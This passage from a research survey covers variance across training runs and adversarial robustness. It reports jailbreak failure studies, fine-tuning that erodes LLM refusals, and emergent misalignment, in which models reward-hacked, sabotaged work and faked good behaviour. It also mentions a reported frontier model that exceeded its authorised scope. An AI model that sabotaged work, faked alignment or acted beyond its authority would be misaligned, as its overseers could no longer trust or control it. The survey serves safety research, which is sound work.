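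Networks with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in their robustness to small, deliberate changes to the input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and tested them with a verifier. This is a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size can flip a network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For changes of up to 0.007 to each pixel, the verifier found proofs for an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks.

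The spread is so wide partly because this limit falls where the networks differ most. If one network's robust radii cluster around 0.006 and another's around 0.008, a limit of 0.007 separates them almost completely, even though the radii differ by only a third. The verifier also timed out after five minutes per image, so a low share may mean that a network is hard to analyse rather than fragile. The accuracies were close partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% on the test set.

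They also tested whether the networks that were more robust on one half of the 100 images were also more robust on the other half. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST, but it fell as low as 0.311 on photographs of frost on Mars, so a seed that looks robust on one sample may not look robust on another.

### Refusal failures in 150 language models

Chatbots from repeated runs can also differ in which harmful requests they fail to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different selections of text, with three random seeds for each selection. They gave each model the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, which produced 150 models.

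Each model answered 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request, 20 times per prompt. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave every model a list of failure rates, one per prompt, and Chang and colleagues computed the correlation between the lists of each pair of models. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, which makes models look less alike than they are. To correct for this, they divided each correlation by

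√(ρₐρᵦ)

where ρₐ and ρᵦ measure how consistent each model's rates are between two halves of its own answers. For example, a measured correlation of 0.90 between models with consistencies of 0.95 becomes about 0.95.

The last column of the table covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and shows the share of them that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

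| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Near-certain failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (different safety-training seed) | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Even unrelated models correlate highly because they all tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the hardest prompts. Chang and colleagues could remove the average difficulty of each request and each disguise on a subset of prompts, and doing so increased the drop for a new pretraining run from 0.210 to 0.525.

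A model's pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the most similar model in the other half of the collection, and in every case the two came from the same pretraining run.

The data recipe mattered much more for how often a model failed, explaining 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate (uncertainty range 12% to 70%). The pretraining run explained another 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. These results are compatible because correlation does not depend on the models' average failure rates. Suppose model A fails on three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and model B 30%, 50% and 70%. Their correlation is 1, although B's failure rate is 20 percentage points higher on every prompt. A third model with rates of 50%, 10% and 30% has the same average as A but a correlation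 of −0.5 with it.

The text used at the end of pretraining can also affect a model's tendency to refuse. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split a pretraining run into branches that differed only in their final text, then gave every branch identical post-training. During the last stage of post-training, the branch trained on safety-related text lost less of its tendency to refuse, on all three tests and with every seed.

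### The same seed, a different model

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of their models twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. The average correlation among the three models was 0.844, although they should have failed on the same prompts if the seed determined the solution. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single pretraining run.

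The likely cause is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over a long run. Chang and colleagues also found that sharing only the starting weights or only the data order did not detectably raise the correlation. A developer who finds an unusually robust model therefore cannot count on reproducing it by reusing its seed.

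The automatic judge missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The authors also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. On these answers, the difference between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that did not was 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels. Replacing the safety data with another public collection left the difference almost unchanged, but all the models came from one family and had similar post-training.

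### Evidence that runs converge

Other studies found that repeated pretraining runs become quite similar. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was stable across random seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with sudden spikes in their training loss. But agreement with a reference run on individual questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25%, as with random answers to four-option questions, a score of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer to about 63% of questions.

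*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the ten seeds to measure how much the models' next-token predictions differed. At first, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between about 16 and 256 training steps, they became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, though all kept improving. After that, they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

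We would expect repeated runs to converge somewhat, because only one set of probabilities minimises the expected loss, and models that get closer to it must also get closer to each other. But the loss is an average, so rare cases have little effect on it. If a context makes up one in a million training tokens, an extra loss of 1 there raises the average by a millionth. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models' predictions of common tokens became similar, but their predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than at the start of training. Disguised harmful requests are also rare in ordinary text, so models could converge on most text and still differ in which of these requests they refuse.

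### What rerunning cannot establish

Differences between runs do not show that training could have found a robust solution. The best of the 100 BERT copies got 66% of the swapped sentences right, which is not much better than guessing. Similarly, if models fail on different prompts, that is no evidence that another run would have refused all of those prompts. Sometimes a lucky run does find a robust solution. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Liška and others in which a few of 5,000 small networks could combine what they had learned in new ways, though most could not. Even if every run fails, a better solution may exist that this training procedure rarely or never finds.

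How much frontier models vary between training runs is unknown. In Chang and colleagues' study, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, all on one data recipe. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters each that differed only in their starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and frontier models cost far more to train.

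## Observations of large systems: game players and safety-trained language models

Because repeated training runs are expensive, researchers mostly study large systems by attacking a single trained system or training it a little further. Go programs are a good first case because winning is clearly defined, the best programs play far better than any human, and they learned by playing against an opponent that was playing to win.

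### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to look ahead. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by self-play, which means training on games against itself.

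Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a hard-coded rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained another adversary against the patched program. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it, which they called a cyclic attack. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

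The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. These last two figures are based on 50 games each and could be off by more than ten percentage points.

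The adversary trained with about 14% of KataGo's computing budget, and amateurs can beat it at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which one was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

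Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings.

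The table shows how well newly trained adversaries did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research group's summary of the work.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
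| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The other attacks in the table use rings of different shapes and sizes. Humans find the variants equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

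The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine-round defence, the new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. But a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Three of the eight intermediate programs had looked hard to beat until the last round's adversary beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the adversaries trained against those three had got stuck in local minima.

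### Average strength and worst-case strength

Self-play mainly improves a program's average strength, which is how well it does against opponents like those it trained with. It does less for worst-case strength, which is how well the program does against the opponent best able to beat it. Suppose a large ring decides one self-play game in 100,000 and KataGo misjudges every ring. Correcting the mistake would change the result of at most 0.001% of its training games, so training would do little to correct it. But an adversary can make a ring appear in nearly every game, so the mistake matters much more for worst-case strength.

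In many image tasks, accuracy on ordinary inputs may conflict with robustness, because fragile features help predict the label. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such inherent conflict, since a perfect player would do well against every opponent. They suspect that playing only against a copy of itself leaves a program in a "local equilibrium", where training does not push either copy to explore the positions that would expose a shared mistake. The vision transformer's failure supports this explanation, because it rules out the convolutional design as the only cause.

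A local equilibrium in this sense is not a local minimum of the loss. How the network judges rings is underspecified, because the self-play data barely constrain it. Adding ring positions to the data narrowed the gap but did not close it, because a network can judge the added rings correctly without learning a rule that covers other rings.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Researchers can train a finished chatbot further on harmless material and see whether it still refuses harmful requests. Companies often fine-tune chatbots this way, for example to improve their coding. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers with unsafe content, as judged by another model.

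In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 10,000 examples of refusals. Both models then had an attack success rate of 0% on a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, the rate rose to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen. Other skills declined less. The researchers had trained separate copies of the models to answer science questions, and the accuracy of these copies fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen.

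These runs probably overstate how much careful fine-tuning weakens safety training. The Llama model with extra safety training also lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is a large drop for 100 examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained the standard versions of the same two models more gently on 3,000 harmless examples. On a different set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama. When they selected examples with medium-sized gradients, the rates rose only to 5.8% and 4.9%.

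Fine-tuning on harmless examples neither rewards nor penalizes refusing harmful requests. Many settings of the weights can fit the new examples equally well, but only some produce a model that refuses harmful requests. Chang and colleagues found that even before any fine-tuning, models from repeated training runs differ in which disguised requests they fail to refuse.

### Refusals in the opening tokens

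Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered a reason why refusals are so easy to disturb. They compared the next-token probabilities of the same models before and after safety training. On harmful requests, these differed mainly in the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal, and even a model without safety training tends to continue refusing once its answer starts that way.

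If refusal depends on how an answer begins, a moderate change to the model can turn most refusals into compliance. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, which is a lead of 4.6 for refusal over compliance on the logit scale. If fine-tuning reduces that lead by 5, the model refuses only about 40% of the time, even if nothing else about it changes.

Guo and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models had largely kept the ability to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without retraining, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with extra safety training. A safe solution therefore lies close to the unsafe one and can be reached with little data.

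Guo and colleagues also argue that the last layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. They replaced that layer's activations in the fine-tuned model with those of the safe model, which restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This is weak evidence, because the network computes its output from the last layer's activations. Copying them should restore nearly all of the lead no matter where in the network the change arose.

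### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far a chatbot's weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. They moved the weights by increasing amounts in a random direction and recorded the attack success rate at each distance. The rate stayed low until a certain distance, then rose abruptly. They called the safe region around the original weights a safety basin.

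The VISAGE score summarises the size of the basin by averaging the safety margin over random changes to the weights. Bach and colleagues used it to measure the effect of harmless fine-tuning on the basin. Fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly selected examples lowered the score from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama. The fine-tuned models still refused most harmful requests, but smaller random changes to their weights would stop them from refusing.

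In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found similar regions for other abilities. They reported that pretraining creates a broad basin for basic abilities, and that later training creates basins for specific ones such as mathematics, coding and safety. Larger models tolerated larger random changes, but the loss rose steeply along the most damaging direction they found.

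### Steep directions inside a wide basin

This difference between random and worst-case directions resolves an apparent conflict with Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that safety depends on a small number of sharply curved directions in weight space. They measure curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how much small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. If the model starts out perfectly trained for safety, a small weight change Δ raises the safety loss by about

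½ ΔᵀFΔ

For a change of length η in a random direction, the loss increases on average by η² × Tr(F)/(2n), where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues of F and n is the number of weights. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and only ten sensitive directions, all equally curved. A change along one of these directions raises the loss 800 million times as much as a random change of the same length on average, so a random change would have to be about 28,000 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount. Tests with random changes can therefore show a wide basin even when a short move along a sensitive direction would end the refusals.

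Some measurements support this. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that changes to fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in its safety loss. Changes to the same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. Guo and colleagues found that curvature was more concentrated in a few directions for safety than for science questions.

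Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers, which seems to contradict Springer and colleagues in one respect. The drop may reflect the model's confidence, because Guo and colleagues' measure uses the gradients on refusals from the safety training set, and those gradients shrink as the model grows more confident in those refusals. Walter and colleagues saw the same effect in image classifiers, with no gain in robustness. For the same reason, the elevenfold rise in last-layer curvature that Guo and colleagues found after fine-tuning could be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause.

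### The fourth-power claim

Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, but its first steps may still avoid the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can then bend the path towards them. Two weights are enough to show how. Let x matter only for the new task and y only for safety. Near the starting point (0, 0), let the fine-tuning loss be

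x + 0.1xy

plus a constant. The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. As training lowers x to about −t, the gradient with respect to y becomes −0.1t, which moves y to about 0.05t². If the safety loss is 500y², it grows as

1.25t⁴

The safety loss is about 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 1.25 at t = 1, so training ten times as long makes the loss roughly 10,000 times as large. A developer who checked only the first steps would conclude that fine-tuning was safe.

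Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. They state that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where γ measures how strongly the curvature bends the path towards the sensitive directions and λ is the curvature of those directions. Their definition of γ already includes that curvature, so multiplying by λ seems to count it twice, but this does not affect the fourth power of t.

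Their description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" assumes that the gradient is at first nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions and that the path then bends towards them. These conditions may not hold, and the result covers only a short period near the start. If the gradient overlaps with those directions from the start, the loss grows as t², which does more damage early on.

The experiments in the paper do not test the fourth power. Springer and colleagues confirmed that the curvature is concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far the total weight change from fine-tuning extends into those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated datasets that badly damaged safety from those that did little harm. With low-rank training, it did not clearly separate them. They did not measure how strongly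 the path bends, because the calculation required too much computation.

Fine-tuning can also leave refusals intact if the objective is designed to preserve them. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) added a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, and made it stronger whenever a monitor flagged the training material as risky. Even after training on explicitly harmful examples, attack success rates stayed between 1.7% and 9.1% across five models, compared with about 97% without the penalty.

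### Flatness-seeking and low-rank updates at two scales

If steep directions make refusals fragile, training that avoids steep regions or restricts weight changes should help preserve them. Guo and colleagues tested one method of each kind, ASAM and LoRA. ASAM is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat minima. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices, so it can change the model in fewer ways. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples.

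| Model | Before | Ordinary: 100 | Ordinary: 5,000 | LoRA: 100 | LoRA: 5,000 | ASAM: 100 | ASAM: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama, extra safety training | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, extra safety training | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 34.2 |

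Guo and colleagues also tested versions of both models with a smaller amount of extra safety training. Averaged over all six models, ASAM lowered the attack success rate by about 28 percentage points at 100 examples and 11 at 5,000, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA lowered it by about 63 and 36 points.

They conclude that both methods prevent an early collapse but not the gradual damage from longer training. This describes ASAM well, but LoRA still helped a lot at 5,000 examples, especially on Qwen. With that many examples, ordinary fine-tuning of the released Llama model lowered its MMLU score from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while LoRA left it at 65%. Each figure averages only two seeds, so small differences mean little. It is also unclear how much of LoRA's benefit comes from avoiding steep directions, because LoRA limits every kind of change.

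### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

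Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in much smaller models with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they investigated why the models did not learn to give bad advice only about medicine. They were able to reach this narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards broad misbehaviour.

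They found that the broad solution was more efficient, because it fitted the bad advice better for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because random changes to the learned weights raised its loss less. In the cow example, gradient descent relied on the grass for a similar reason. Stability here is a kind of flatness, so the flatter solution is the one developers would want less.

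Later work examined how the broad solution changes a model internally. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it strengthens internal features linked to villainous characters in the pretraining text, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the misalignment. Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. When they trained all the weights on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, the weight changes overlapped with the safety-sensitive directions about as much as when they trained on openly harmful data. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes the model's activations and the other its weights.

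MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks to earn reward also began to sabotage other work and fake good behaviour. Safety training on chat-like requests made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with tools. Tests that resembled the safety training would therefore have missed the problem.

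### A frontier model that exceeded its authorised scope

Developers of the largest systems also find unwanted behaviour, but rarely publish enough to explain it. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

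This observation is consistent with several causes. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks even when the model exceeded its authority, which would be a fault in the objective. The training tasks may instead have left open how the model should act in situations they did not cover. Or training may have stopped short of a solution that would have earned more reward. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how such actions affected the training reward and whether models from other runs behaved the same way.

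## Training against hard cases: adversarial training, group objectives and better data

Suppose 90% of a model's inputs are common cases and 10% are rare ones. Model A errs on 2% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones, for an average error of 5.8%. Model B errs on 7% of each, so its average is 7%. Training that minimises average error will select A, although B is far better on the rare cases. A better optimiser would not help, because A has the lower average. Developers can get B by changing the objective, for instance to minimise the error of the worst group, or by changing the data. If rare cases made up half of the examples, A's average error would be 21% and B's would still be 7%.

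### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss an adversary could cause by changing the input within a limit. It looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on an input x with label y, E is the average over the data, δ is the adversary's change to the input, and ε is the limit on the size of δ. For images, researchers usually measure δ by the largest change to any single colour value and set ε to 8/255, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

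Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for each image:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Raise each value by a small amount where the gradient is positive, and lower it by the same amount where it is negative.
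4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times. Then use the altered image, with its original label, for one ordinary update of the weights.

Ten rounds require ten extra forward and backward passes for every weight update, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. A faster method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full ε in a single step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that this can work almost as well if it starts from a random point, but that it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within a few epochs while still withstanding the single-step attack. A single step finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear within the budget, and the network can learn a curved loss surface where the step lands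 on a harmless image while harmful ones remain nearby.

For a linear model, we can solve the inner problem exactly. In the cow example, if the adversary can change the input by a length of at most ε, the worst-case loss is

(|w₁ + 10w₂ − 1| + ε‖w‖)²

For any ε between zero and 10.05, the weights that minimise this are (1, 10)/101, which rely on the grass for 99% of the output. Adversarial training would therefore shift even a model that initially relied on the outline towards relying on the grass. It protects against small changes to both inputs, but not against a change of background from grass to beach.

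The same limitation appears in practice. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out that defences trained on one type of perturbation give no guarantee against others and sometimes make the network more vulnerable to them. Go programs trained against one kind of ring attack still lost to attacks that used rings of other shapes.

### A landscape that is harder to search

If ε is above 10.05 in the cow example, the best weights are zero and the model gives the same output for every input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that a large enough budget has this effect on linear classifiers in general. They illustrate the change with a single weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^θ). An adversary with budget ε turns this into

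ln(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|))

Without an adversary, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 is 0.5, so gradient descent lowers θ. With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 just below zero to 0.8 just above it. Both are positive, so gradient descent still lowers θ. With ε = 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the model learns nothing.

Deep networks showed similar difficulties. Liu and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial budgets from 0 to 8/255. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller during the first 2,000 updates and the networks stayed closer to their starting weights. At the end of training, the gradients had not vanished and the minima were sharper. In narrow networks, every ReLU neuron in a layer can output zero for all training examples. The gradient then cannot reach the earlier layers, and the network outputs a constant.

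Adversarial training can therefore get stuck at a less robust solution even when a better one exists. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers have made small robust networks by removing weights from large ones, but that adversarial training with a constant budget often fails to find such networks. Solutions from separate adversarial training runs are also less well connected than those from ordinary training, because the paths between them pass through regions of higher loss.

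Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by starting with a budget of zero and raising it gradually. For an 18-layer residual network, this lowered the error rate under a strong attack from 57.3% to 55.7% and barely changed the error on unaltered images. At least on this network, the better search removed only a small part of the error under attack.

### Large steps in adversarial training

Earlier theory mostly assumed tiny steps, which practitioners do not use. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed gradient descent with any constant step size. They began with a linear classifier and an adversary who can change each input value by up to c. The loss on one example is then

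ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If some linear classifier can withstand the adversary on every training example, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. Large steps therefore do not undo the robust implicit bias. However, the distance to that direction shrinks only in proportion to (ln ln t)/(ln t), where t is the number of steps. This quantity is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.15 after a billion.

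The loss can also stay high for a long time. For any number of steps T above a minimum that depends on c, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. It contains one example with one large input value and a huge number of tiny ones. The adversary can reverse each tiny value, so the best weight for it is zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and the combined errors outweigh the progress on the large value. The construction rules out a general guarantee, but it needs 1.6 billion tiny values for T = 100, so it is weak evidence about typical data.

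Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, found a related obstacle for squared-error loss. For one class of Gaussian inputs, no constant learning rate guarantees that stochastic gradient descent moves steadily towards a minimiser. Attacked examples still have nonzero losses and gradients at the solution, whereas in ordinary training without noise the gradients vanish there.

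Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness in several kinds of neural network. It rose at first, as in ordinary training, but then fell well below the edge-of-stability limit of 2/η. Liu and colleagues had found sharper minima under larger budgets, but they used mini-batches and cross-entropy, while Feng and Paudice used full-batch training and squared error.

### Robust accuracy so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defended networks under the same attacks. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, explains that the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, some with access to the network's weights and some without. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, from a copy of the leaderboard dated April 2026. All the networks are wide residual networks, and the numbers in their names give depth and width.

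| Network and training | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 34-10, Madry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 70-16, adversarial training | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 70-16, adversarial training | from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 70-16, adversarial training | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
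| 94-16, adversarial training (highest) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Attacks can fool even the best network on more than a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top network on RobustBench reaches 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack might fool the networks on more images. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack designed against it, so it lost first place. Four other defences on the list have robust accuracies below 2%.

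### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple dataset on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Each of many weak features equals a small number times the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

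If 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 times the label, their average has the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses the sign of that mean and makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data cannot remove this conflict, because different classifiers maximize ordinary and robust accuracy.

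Photographs may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value. An adversary who moved both images by 8/255, or 0.031, would close less than a third of that gap. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist, though it might be hard to learn from a limited sample.

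The leaderboard results suggest that a shortage of data accounts for much of the trade-off. For the 70-16 network, the entry trained with 50 million added synthetic images has 8 points higher clean accuracy and nearly 14 points higher robust accuracy than the entry without them. The entries also differ in some training details, so the images may not explain the whole gain. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports improving both accuracies over standard adversarial training, in this case by changing the training method.

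Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where the ordinary accuracy of the same design was known, the robust networks trailed by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. These averages include many early defences. A 28-10 network trained with 20 million synthetic images reaches 92.44% on CIFAR-10, 3.6 points below Bunzel's figure for ordinary training of that design.

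Developers can also choose how to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied a setting that controls this balance in two residual networks, and robust accuracy rose as clean accuracy fell. Another RobustBench entry combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

Another reason perfect robust accuracy may be out of reach is that some attacks change what a picture appears to show, so even people misclassify it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the leading network, predict from scaling trends that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is about how well they estimate people do on the attacked images.

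### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the idea of a worst case to known groups of examples. If L_g is the average loss on group g, it solves

min over w of max over g of L_g(w)

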